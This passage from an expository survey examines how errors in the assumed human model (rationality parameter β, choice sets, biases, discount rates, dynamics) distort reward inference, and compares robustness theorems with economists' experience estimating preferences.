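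More generally, the damage may not last because a learner can make up for too high a β by shrinking the reward, since only the product of the two affects its predictions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a Boltzmann-rational person's values from her orders, then does whatever it estimates to be best. They proved that a wrong β changes none of the robot's actions if it uses the reward function that best fits her orders. If it takes a Bayesian average over reward functions instead, a wrong β can change its actions, because the β it assumes sets how quickly the evidence overrides its prior. Skalse and Abate likewise find that any error in β is harmless to the Boltzmann model when data are unlimited.

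*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) uses a method for competitive games that first estimates the ratio of reward to noise, then assumes the reward's overall size. In its simulations, assuming a size up to ten times too large or too small barely affected the inferred relative importance of features.

This makes it less risky than it sounds to leave β at 1, the usual practice described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), as long as the reward can take any size.

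### When the damage lasts

Ghosal and colleagues fixed the reward's overall size by requiring the squares of the four tile values to sum to 1, so a learner with too high a β couldn't compensate by shrinking the values. That restriction can turn temporary overconfidence into a permanent error.

Suppose someone looking for a flat cares equally about quiet and light, with a weight of 0.71 on each so that the squares sum to 1. Each pair of flats she sees differs by one unit in quiet or one unit in light, but never both. With a true β of 1, she picks the better flat 67% of the time. A learner that fixes β at 10 and gives her the correct weights would predict 99.9%, so each of her many mistakes would count heavily against those weights. Even with unlimited data, its best fit is a weight of almost 1 on one feature and about 0.08 on the other. This fits better because it predicts one kind of choice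 well, while the correct weights predict both badly. Which feature gets the larger weight depends on chance variation in the data. A machine acting on the result might choose her a flat next to a motorway because it is slightly sunnier.

A learner that fixes β at 0.1 gets her weights right. It can't make them large enough to explain why she picks the better flat 67% of the time, so its best fit uses both features as much as the restriction allows. The contrast supports the advice to err on the low side, but it depends on the data and on the size of the error. If the flats had differed in quiet and light in a balanced mix of combinations, the learner with β = 10 would also have found equal weights. So would a learner that assumed β = 2. Without the restriction on size, the learner with β = 10 would have given each feature a weight of 0.07.

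Removing the restriction can reverse the advice. Suppose one flat is better than another by 1, the person's true β is 1, and the learner watches her choose many times. If it assumes β = 10, it infers a gap of 0.1. If it assumes β = 0.1, it infers a gap of 10. Both assumptions rank the flats correctly. But suppose the better flat also takes extra effort to get, and the learner already has the right figure for the burden of that effort on her. Assuming β = 10, it will accept a burden of at most 0.1 to gain 1, so it can lose her up to 0.9. Assuming β = 0.1, which credits her with too little ability, it will accept a burden of up to 10 for the same gain, so it can lose her up to 9, ten times as much.

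Rescaling also fails when one reward function has to explain several kinds of feedback with different levels of noise. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with β = 0.1 when they gave demonstrations and β = 10 when they compared two walks, and let the learner choose which kind of feedback to ask for. A learner that assumed β = 1 for everything chose its questions badly, partly because it underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and so passed up the best evidence available.

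They also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when people are equally noisy at both. Someone choosing almost at random from every possible walk will usually pick one that reveals little about her values, but a comparison can limit her to two walks, either of which would be revealing.

The same difficulty arises when different people share one reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes methods that give each annotator a separate β, though many assume that a person's β is the same in every context. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) let β depend on information about the annotator and learn it together with the reward. A single shared β is a special case of their model, which also allows a negative β for someone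 who tends to pick the worse answer.

### Can a lower β stand in for a bias?

Boltzmann noise is a poor description of someone who consistently errs in the same direction. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a well-chosen β could still reduce the resulting errors. Their simulated people had ordinary noise and one of three biases like those Chan and colleagues had modelled. Some were short-sighted, some judged an experience by its most intense moment (an *extremal* bias), and some were optimists or pessimists. The learner had no model of these biases and could only fit β in the calibration round.

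For short-sighted people and those with the extremal bias, fitting β lowered regret compared with assuming β = 1. When people had both biases, average regret fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while a learner with a perfect model of the biases reached 0.05. With short-sighted people, just lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 reduced regret, and raising it to 5 increased regret. For optimists and pessimists, fitting β made almost no difference, and regret rose as the bias grew stronger.

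Part of the explanation is that the best β for a short-sighted person was much the same across reward functions, so a β estimated on one task carried over to the next, while the best β for an optimist varied. At the most extreme levels of optimism and pessimism, no reward function came close to explaining the person's behaviour. When people were extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann model matched their behaviour well, but the learner still did worse than one with the correct model because many reward functions matched the behaviour equally well.

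Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person pursued five reward functions set by the researchers, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key. They estimated β from four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth. Using the estimated β instead of assuming β = 1 improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and learning in which the machine chose what to ask (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. Seven people is a very small sample. The study also compared a measured β with a default one, so it is evidence for measuring β but provides little evidence on whether to guess low when nobody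 can measure it.

Lowering β can't correct the ranking when people pick the worse option most of the time, as with the snacks chosen on the spot. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* with questions that psychologists use to provoke errors in reasoning. They trained a language model on data they had built so that the biased answer was preferred three times out of four. The model's rate of correct answers fell from 42% to about 2%, whether β was set to 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

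Giving each comparison its own β produced much better results. A second language model estimated how likely it was that the preferred answer reflected a bias, and β fell towards zero as that estimate rose. The researchers simulated the annotators and used a few labelled examples of each bias to correct the second model's judgements. The trained model then answered correctly 68% of the time. The gain depended on how well the second model recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points where the second model was right more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most where it did little better than chance. The improvement therefore came from knowing where people go wrong, and a learner that simply trusted everyone less would not have achieved it.

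### Options the person never had

People can also do worse than a learner expects because they were unable to carry out the better options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but the arm is so hard to steer that the best she can do is spill three-quarters of the coffee. Suppose the learner considers only two reward functions, one for keeping the cup upright and one for spilling. If it assumes that she could have made any movement the arm is capable of, it concludes that she wanted to spill, because most of those movements spill less than hers did. This happens at every positive β. If it compares her movement only with clumsier ones that spill more, it infers that she wanted the cup upright.

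Jonnavittula and Losey prove that the two errors have different worst cases. They assume that the person always picks her best option, that the learner's assumed choice set includes whatever she picked, and that no two options are worth exactly the same to her. From each choice, the learner rules out every reward function under which something else in the assumed set would have been better. If the assumed set leaves out some of her real options, the true reward function survives, because her choice is still the best of those that remain. At worst, the assumed set contains only her actual choice, and the learner learns nothing because every reward function fits that choice equally well. If the assumed set contains options she didn't have, one of them may be better by her own values than what she picked. The learner then rules out the true reward function and can become certain of a wrong one.

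Waiting for the person to reveal her choice set doesn't work well, because people teaching a robot rarely show it bad examples. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if she can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and her β is 5, the chance that she flips it even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their method instead constructs alternatives from the movements she made. It adds small random errors to those movements, or works out what would have happened if she had given fewer commands or held the joystick steadier.

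In a test of this, ten students used a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-jointed arm through three tasks. The tasks were to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker while the arm jittered, and carry coffee with an arm that tilted as it moved. The students gave three to five demonstrations of each task. A standard learner, which assumed they could have made any movement, reproduced their flawed demonstrations. The new method estimated their goals more accurately and had lower regret, and the students rated it significantly higher (p < 0.01).

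The study also tested a learner that compared each demonstration only with randomly altered versions of it. This learner also underestimated the students' choice sets but did worse than the full method, so a small choice set was not enough, and the alternatives in it mattered too. The researchers designed the method with disabled users of assistive robots in mind, but the participants were students with an average age of 22.

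### Missing options and imaginary ones

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, start from a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper packet, which has more peanuts in it. A learner that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. (Economists face the same problem with shoppers who overlook products.)

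Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by whether the learner left out real options, added imaginary ones, or both, and by whether the person had access to the best option in the two sets combined. They consider only cases where the learner's set includes what she chose, since otherwise the learner would detect the error. This leaves five classes. For each class, they simulated 24 cases in which a person picked the best route from a random choice set on a grid with patches of lava. They measured regret against a learner given her real choice set, so negative regret means the mistaken learner did better.

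| Class | The learner's choice set | Person had the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | leaves out real options | yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | adds imaginary options | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | does both | yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | adds imaginary options | no | 0.23 |
| B3 | does both | no | 2.06 |

The results for A1 and A2 are equal and opposite. In both classes the person has the best option and picks it, so swapping her real choice set with the one the learner assumes would not change her choice. The swap would turn a case of A1 into a case of A2, and the learner would gain in one whatever it lost in the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if every pair of choice sets is as likely as the same pair swapped, and the person would make the same choice from either set, then the expected regret is zero.

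The theorem is about averages, and individual cases in A1 and A2 varied widely. It also assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction, which is often not true in practice. A system that always assumes people could have done anything makes the same kind of error every time, so its errors don't cancel out.

B3 is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the learner's set. In one example she had only two routes, both bad, and she took the one that crossed slightly less lava. The learner's set left out the other route and included several shorter routes with less lava that she didn't have. The learner concluded that she wanted long walks and lava, the opposite of the truth. This can't happen in B2 unless she had only one option, because the learner's set includes the worse options she turned down. A few extreme cases account for most of the average regret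 in B3. The highest regret was 24.7, while the median in every class was zero.

A more realistic error also led to high regret. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who took the word "goal" to mean the end of the route and so considered only routes that finished there. The learner wrongly assumed she had also considered one route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, which produced a regret of 0.67.

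Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a large choice set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one, based on comparing the worst that can happen when a learner only leaves out options with the worst that can happen when it only adds them. The worst case for adding options occurs in B2, where the person lacked the best option. Freedman and colleagues also found this more harmful on average than leaving out options (0.23 against 0.04). Their case for a large set comes mainly from B3, where the learner both adds and leaves out options, and Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs don't cover that.

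They also disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that extra options make a learner overconfident, but in Freedman and colleagues' simulations the learners in A2 were underconfident on average and those in A1 were overconfident. The difference comes from β. Suppose a shopper either prefers flashy packets to plain ones by 1 or has the opposite preference, and she takes a flashy one. With one packet of each kind in the assumed choice set and β = 1, a learner that started at 50% becomes 73% sure that she likes flashy packets. Adding a second, nearly identical flashy packet to the set lowers its confidence to 67%, because someone who likes flashy packets could easily have taken the other one. Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs assume a person who never errs. Even the slightest preference between the two flashy packets would decide which one she took, so the extra packet wouldn't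 weaken the evidence.

A small choice set is therefore safe only if the person really had every option in it. If the learner is wrong about even a few, it may end up in B3. Jonnavittula and Losey reduce this risk by building the set from clumsier versions of what she did, which she could probably have managed. This is harder with the peanuts, because the learner can know that a packet was on the shelf without knowing whether she saw it.

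## What do the theorems say about small errors in the human model?

A designer who knows her human model will never be exact wants to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Theorems are better suited to this question than simulations, because a theorem can cover every error of a certain kind, while a simulation tests one error at a time, usually in a very small world. Two groups of researchers have proved results that seem to conflict. One group finds that tiny errors in the model can ruin the inferred values, and the other that small errors do little harm.

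### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate define misspecification as the learner assuming that one function, f, maps rewards to policies when the person really follows another, g. They ask when a learner with the wrong f and unlimited data will still infer a reward function close enough to the real one.

The theorems use two standards for "close enough". Under the first, two reward functions are equivalent if they make the same policies optimal. The second is stricter and requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

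Under either standard, they call f *robust* to g if four conditions hold:

- If f gives the same policy for one reward function as g gives for another, the two reward functions are equivalent.
- If f gives the same policy for two reward functions, those two are equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were correct.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce.
- f and g are different, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

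Lemma 2.2 gives a simple test of whether an assumed human model f is robust to the person's true behavior g. If f would succeed when correct, it is robust to g exactly when the person behaves as f predicts for someone with equivalent values. An error in β passes this test because it has the same effect as multiplying every reward by a positive constant, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

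If the learner has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only errors in β, which can be any size and can even depend on what the person values. If the learner only has to find the optimal policies, the person's mistakes can follow any pattern, but she must take every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains why a model in which people always act optimally is not robust to any error. A model can tolerate an error only if its predictions depend on some feature of the reward function that doesn't matter for the purpose. The Boltzmann model's predictions depend on the overall size of the rewards, so an error in β changes only the inferred size. An optimal person's behaviour shows only which policies are optimal, so there is no irrelevant feature for an error to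 change.

### Why robustness can run one way

A model f can be robust to g without g being robust to f, because the assumed model must be able to produce everything the true one produces. Suppose a learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, but the person answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed of their raters. When one option is far better, she picks it only about 95% of the time. The Boltzmann model can produce any percentage between 0 and 100, so the learner infers a reward gap of about 2.9 and ranks the options correctly.

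Now suppose the learner assumes the random answers but the person doesn't give any. If one option is better by 4, she picks it 98% of the time. No reward function in the learner's model can have her pick it more than 95% of the time, so the model is not robust to her behavior.

Failing this condition isn't always harmful. Skalse and Abate include it because they want their results to hold for every algorithm, and they think most reasonable algorithms wouldn't need it. In this example, a learner that looks for the best fit would make the gap as large as possible. It would still rank the options correctly, but it couldn't tell a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

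The failure is more serious when the model leaves out present bias, because no single difference in value between the options can produce both salad rates in the snack example, 27% when the person chooses on the spot and 88% when she chooses ahead of time. A person without present bias would pick the salad 98% of the time on both occasions, and a learner whose model includes the bias can match this by setting it to zero.

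The framework doesn't strictly cover a learner that infers the strength of a bias, because f gives only one policy for each reward function. But f could be extended to take a bias strength as well as a reward function. The learner would then be safe only if every combination of the two that matched the person's behaviour contained a reward function equivalent to the person's own.

A free bias parameter lets the learner reproduce more kinds of behaviour, but also gives it more ways to explain the same behaviour. Suppose the learner knows that the snack is worth 6 and sees only on-the-spot choices, in which the person picks the salad 27% of the time. The salad could be worth 5 to a person with no bias, or 10 to a person who gives later benefits half weight. These two explanations rank the foods in opposite orders.

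If two models can produce exactly the same policies, and a learner that assumes the first is robust when the second is true, then the reverse also holds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves that if a learner with the correct model couldn't identify the person's values up to equivalence, no learner with a wrong model can be robust. This result concerns guarantees with unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict Bajgar and colleagues' finding that a learner with very few demonstrations did best when it assumed too low a β.

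### A discount rate that is off by 0.01

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount rate or in the *transition dynamics* (the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes). For the discount rate, the only exceptions are environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

Suppose a person's discount rate is 0.9, and a certain action gives her 1 unit of reward now and nothing later. The learner assumes a discount rate of 0.89. It can infer from her choices that the action is worth 1 in total, but not when the reward arrives. One reward function that fits her choices gives her 8,901 now and takes away 10,000 one step later, because 8,901 − 0.89 × 10,000 = 1. At her real discount rate, these rewards would be worth 8,901 − 0.9 × 10,000 = −99. A machine that used this reward function with the correct discount rate would avoid an action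 that she likes.

An error in the transition dynamics can have a similar effect. For example, a bet that wins or loses 10,000 has an expected value of 0 if the chance of winning is 50%, but 200 if the chance is 51%.

These examples depend on huge rewards that nearly cancel out, and a learner biased toward simpler explanations would probably avoid them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the learner is restricted to some reward functions. For instance, if only one transition carries a reward, the discount rate has no effect on which policies are optimal, so an error in it does no harm.

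In their 2023 paper, they presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking of policies, and left the question for later work. To study it, they needed a measure of the distance between two reward functions. Straight-line distance can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by a thousand gives a function far from the original that ranks policies the same way. A reward function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, which reverses the ranking.

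They therefore used a *STARC* metric (short for "standardised reward comparison"). It removes the parts of each reward function that never affect the ranking of policies, rescales the rest to length 1, and takes half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this distance bounds worst-case regret above and below, up to constant factors. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, while a large one means that some choice between policies could go badly wrong. Regret here is the loss as a share of the difference between the best policy and the worst.

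By this measure, their guess was wrong. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that however close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, the learned reward function can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true reward function, which is an angle of 60 degrees between the two once standardised. The same holds for errors in the transition dynamics, while an error in β still does no harm. They leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, the kind of present bias that Evans and colleagues modelled.

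They also considered people whose behaviour can differ from the model's predictions in any way, as long as the difference is small. They proved that no *continuous* human model can guarantee a distance below 1. A model is continuous if small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour. The Boltzmann model is continuous, so the result applies to it.

This can happen when people are almost indifferent. At β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 picks tea 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% for someone who prefers coffee by 0.01. A learner whose human model is off by half a percentage point can mistake one for the other. The STARC metric ignores the size of preferences, so it treats these two people as complete opposites, although each would lose only 0.01 by getting the wrong drink.

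Holding the overall size of the rewards constant doesn't remove the problem. Most of that size could come from rewards that cancel out, such as a penalty for entering a room and an equal reward for leaving it, so the part that affects choices could still be tiny.

### When the damage is in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward function by a set of numbers, θ, and study a learner that picks the θ under which the observed behaviour is most likely. They measure the learner's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ, and the human model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over what the person really does.

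This measure heavily penalises a model for ruling out things that people do. If a person takes an option 10% of the time and the model predicts 0.1%, the divergence is 0.37. If the person takes it 0.1% of the time and the model predicts 10%, the divergence is only 0.10. As the 0.1% falls to zero, the divergence becomes infinite in the first case but rises only to about 0.11 in the second.

By this standard, it is safer to expect too many kinds of behaviour than too few. A model in which people never make mistakes does worst, because a single mistake makes the divergence infinite. However, a model doesn't need many parameters to allow for many kinds of behaviour. The Boltzmann model has only one, β, and gives every action some probability. A more elaborate model with a strong bias fixed in advance could almost rule out patient behaviour.

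Hong and colleagues first prove a pessimistic theorem about continuous actions, such as the force on a joystick. For any human model and any set of observed actions, there is a person who differs from the model by as little as one likes but whose values the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Each observed action is also that person's most likely action in its situation, so the failure doesn't come from data that contain only rare mistakes.

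In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. Her true θ is near 0, but she is drawn to a tiny window around 1 a billion times more strongly than the model predicts. The learner sees her choose 1 and concludes that θ is near 1.

If the window is a trillionth wide, she picks a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, and the divergence is only about 0.006. The number 1 is her most likely choice in the sense that probability is most concentrated there, but a dataset containing only 1s would be very unusual. Hong and colleagues regard such cases as unlikely in practice, since the person's bias has to fall on exactly the actions the learner happens to see.

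Their optimistic theorem averages over the datasets that a person would really produce. It states that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the average is over the situations the person visits, given her true values. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the error. The theorem assumes that only one θ fits the data best, and that the policies are *strongly log-concave*. This means that as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability always curves downwards by at least a certain amount, c.

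Log-concavity rules out a person who stops preferring an action as θ rises and then starts preferring it again. This assumption can fail even for someone who plans well. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move if θ is 4 or less, or 6 or more, but not in between.

Even when the assumption holds, the limit may be too high to be useful. Suppose the learner knows that the snack is worth 6, considers values between 2 and 10 for the salad, and sees only on-the-spot choices. It infers that the salad is worth 5 when the true value is 10, a squared error of 25. The divergence is 2.4 and c is at most 0.018, so the theorem's limit on the squared error is at least 267. Even without the theorem, the squared error can't exceed 64, because the values are between 2 and 10.

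A learner can also rank options correctly when the divergence is large. In the earlier example of two flats, the learner that assumed β = 10 instead of 1 ranked them correctly, although the divergence was 2.1. The smaller gap that the learner inferred counts as an error under Hong and colleagues' measure but not under the STARC metric.

### Myopia, false dynamics and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the divergence for two specific biases. One is *myopia*, which they model as a discount rate that is too low. If the person's rate is γ\* and the learner assumes γ, the divergence is at most

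2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ\*)].

The other bias is a false belief about the transition dynamics. The divergence is then at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the dynamics) / (1 − γ)². The error in the dynamics is the largest total difference between the believed and true next-state probabilities after any action.

Both limits shrink to zero as the error does, but they can be large. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit for myopia is 500, while even a model that picks among the five actions at random cannot have a divergence above 1.6. The formulas therefore show that a small enough error is harmless, but they don't show that a realistic error is small enough.

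The experiments are better evidence about realistic errors. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1, with lava in the way and a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some underestimated that chance and others were myopic. The learner assumed the people had neither bias and tried to infer the value of the goal. Its error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

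The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires engines to land a craft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was from how the craft flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engines' power, and others had not finished learning the game.

Finally, the researchers recorded ten people playing a version of the game with simpler controls, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's model of the pilot was nearly optimal at first, and as the researchers mixed in more of the imitation policy, the error in the inferred position fell steadily.

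This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had only one number to infer, and its human model improved by moving straight towards the policy that was treated as the true one. A designer who adds a bias from a psychology textbook has no such policy to aim for, and might introduce one error while correcting another.

### Wrong beliefs about a hidden situation

A learner can also be wrong about the situation in which people make their choices. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers a system that learns from comparisons but can't see everything that matters. For example, a chatbot sees a user's words but not the user's goals or mood. It has to estimate these using a model of how they change and how they affect what it observes. If that model is slightly wrong, the estimates will be wrong too, and the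 errors can build up over a conversation.

The upper limit on the error in the inferred reward has three parts. The first comes from having a finite number of comparisons, and it halves when that number quadruples. The second comes from the learner's wrong beliefs. The third comes from *regularisation*, an adjustment that stabilises the estimate where the data contain little information. The second and third parts grow with the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires cutting that error to about a quarter. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce them.

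Like Hong and colleagues' theorem, this one guarantees that small errors have limited effects, but it needs strong assumptions. The hidden state must change in a way that soon makes old errors irrelevant. If observations nearly always reveal the hidden state, any two states must share more than three-quarters of their probabilities for the next state. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that this condition can be too strict for situations that change slowly or predictably.

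The formula can also multiply the parts due to limited data and wrong beliefs by a large number, about 150 if the total rewards of two conversations can differ by up to 5. The theorem assumes that people compare options exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so it covers a learner that is wrong about the situation but not one that is wrong about how people choose.

### Why both kinds of result can be true

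The pessimistic theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every possible reward function, including those with huge rewards that nearly cancel out. The optimistic theorems limit how large the rewards can be. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single θ fits best, which rules out cases where the learner could explain the same behaviour with either a simple reward or a pair of huge ones.

In the discounting example, limiting the size of the rewards makes the error in value much smaller. Suppose every reward is between −10 and 10. A learner that assumes a discount rate of 0.89 could still explain the person's behaviour with a gain of 9.9 now and a loss of 10 a step later, because 9.9 − 0.89 × 10 = 1. At her true rate of 0.9, this is worth 0.9, so the error in the discount rate changes the value by only 0.1, instead of turning 1 into −99 as it did without the limit.

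An error of 0.1 can still matter if her preference is weak. If the action were worth only 0.05 to her, the learner could infer a gain of 8.95 followed by a loss of 10. At her true discount rate, this sequence is worth −0.05, so the machine would avoid an action she slightly prefers. The STARC metric would count this as a serious error because it ignores the size of preferences, while Hong and colleagues' measure would count it as a small one if θ were the value of the action. Whether she would mind depends on how many such choices the machine makes for her, since small losses can add up.

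A designer could reduce the risk by limiting the rewards further or by ruling out those that cancel. But Skalse and Abate point out that this isn't straightforward, because the person's real reward function has to be among those that remain.

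## What happened when economists estimated preferences with too simple a model?

Economists have spent decades inferring what people want from what they buy, and have often reanalyzed the same purchases with a richer model. Comparing the results gives some evidence of how large the errors from too simple a model are in practice, which theorems can't show.

Their main tool is the *structural model*, an explicit account of what people want, what they know, which options they have and how they choose. It therefore contains both a reward function and a human model. A researcher estimates the model's unknown numbers from data, then changes a price or a rule in the model and works out how people would respond and whether they would be better off. Since nobody knows people's true preferences, comparing a simple model with a richer one shows how much a simplification matters, but it doesn't prove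 that the richer model is right.

### Assuming that everyone has the same tastes

Plain logit, the simplest model in common use, applies the Boltzmann formula to a whole population as if it were one person. In this formula, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options doesn't depend on which other options are available, which leads to odd predictions about how people switch.

Suppose a petrol car and an electric car each have half the market, and a second, identical electric car goes on sale. Plain logit predicts that each car will get a third of the market, so the petrol car's share falls from 50% to 33%. But suppose half the buyers value an electric car 3 units more than a petrol car, and the other half value it 3 units less. The new car then takes most of its buyers from the other electric car, and the petrol car's share falls only to 47%, about a fifth of the fall that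 plain logit predicts.

*Mixed logit* gives each person their own weights on the features of a product. The researcher estimates how these weights vary across the population, and the model averages the logit probabilities over that variation. Train writes in a textbook chapter that mixed logit removes three limits of plain logit by letting tastes vary across people, allowing any pattern of switching between products, and letting unobserved influences persist from one choice to the next.

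McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that under mild conditions a mixed logit can come as close as one likes to the choice probabilities of any model in which people maximise utility. The mixed logit may need complicated functions of the products' features to do this, and the theorem doesn't establish how many varying tastes it needs or guarantee that the data can identify the weights.

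Economists compared plain logit with mixed logit on a survey about California's plans to require cleaner vehicles, in which 4,654 people each chose among six hypothetical vehicles. The weight on price nearly doubled, from 0.19 in plain logit to 0.36 in mixed logit, and most other weights grew too. Plain logit treats differences in taste as extra noise, so its weights shrink, just as they do when a learner assumes too high a β.

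If every weight shrank by the same factor, the trade-offs between features would stay the same. Dividing each weight by the weight on price shows that some trade-offs survived and others didn't:

| Feature | Plain logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|
| Longer range | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Less pollution | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Faster acceleration | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Lower running costs | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Sports utility body | 4.4 | 2.5 |
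| More luggage space | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Electric instead of petrol | −1.0 | −4.3 |

The last row covers buyers with neither a college education nor a short commute. They appear mildly averse to electric cars under plain logit. Mixed logit gives a much stronger average dislike but also wide variation, which implies that about a third of them would prefer an electric car, all else equal.

McFadden and Train also ran simulations in which they knew everyone's tastes. In one, half the people gave one feature a weight of 2 and ignored another, and the other half did the reverse. Plain logit estimated weights close to the average, 1 for each feature. Those averages could be useful to a shop deciding what to stock, but a value learner that applied them to individuals would be wrong about every person.

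The difference in tastes was also hard to detect. With 1,000 choices, a statistical test found it about half the time, and in another simulation only 16% of the time. McFadden and Train therefore advise researchers who use such tests to err towards allowing too much variation in taste. This approach is limited, because in their survey several different combinations of varying tastes fitted the answers about equally well.

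### Assuming that buyers are fully informed

Mixed logit still treats every choice as evidence of taste, even when the buyer has the facts wrong. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, studied a firm that had more than 50,000 employees and offered a choice of two health plans. One plan was comprehensive, and the other had a lower premium but a high *deductible*, the amount people must pay themselves before the insurance starts to pay. Both plans covered the same doctors and treatments.

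Many employees chose the comprehensive plan even though the other plan would have saved them a lot of money on average without much added risk. If they were fully informed, they must have disliked risk intensely. But when the researchers surveyed a random sample of 4,500 employees, about 20% of respondents wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. On average, those with this false belief gave up $2,267 more to have the comprehensive plan than those who knew the truth.

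Handel and Kolstad expressed their estimates of risk aversion as the largest loss a person would accept in a bet with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing that amount. Someone who doesn't mind risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000. For the average employee, the estimate was $367 in a model that assumed employees had full information. Allowing for inertia, the tendency to stay in last year's plan, raised it to $812. Adding the survey's measures of what people knew and how much trouble they expected each plan to be raised it to $913.

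These differences affect judgements about policy. The firm later withdrew the comprehensive plan, and Handel and Kolstad estimated that the added risk would cost employees $511 per person in the model with neither inertia nor misinformation, $148 with inertia alone, and $62 with both.

The added risk has to be weighed against a saving, because people who pay more of their own medical bills use less care. In the model with inertia alone, the saving justifies the risk only if a 1% rise in the price of care reduces its use by at least 0.28%. In the full model, 0.178% is enough. In a well-known experiment, the research organisation RAND estimated the reduction at about 0.18%, which makes the change narrowly worthwhile under the full model but not under the simpler one. However, this calculation assumes that the care people give up is worth nothing to them. If they value it at the share of the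 price they would have paid, the threshold rises to 0.407% in the simpler model and 0.258% in the full one, and the change is not worthwhile under either.

Handel and Kolstad stress that leaving out misinformation could also have made people seem less risk-averse than they are. In this firm, people knew too little about the riskier plan, so their ignorance looked like risk aversion. If they had known too little about the safer plan instead, the error would have gone the other way. A designer who knows only that people are misinformed can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimate of risk aversion.

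The result also depends on which influences on a person's choice count towards her welfare. Handel and Kolstad assume that a false belief about a plan affects whether someone chooses it, but not how well off she is once she has it. This is reasonable for a mistake about which doctors a plan covers. It is less clearly reasonable for the trouble people expect when using a plan, because that trouble may be real, so they tried several assumptions about how it affects welfare.

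Correcting people's mistakes doesn't always help, even when economists have identified them correctly. In *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection* (2015), Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn used estimates from the same firm to simulate policies that reduce such mistakes. In the simulations, the policies worsened *adverse selection*, as people with low medical costs left the comprehensive plan and the remaining group was more expensive to insure. The market for that plan nearly collapsed, and welfare fell.

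### Assuming that buyers consider every option

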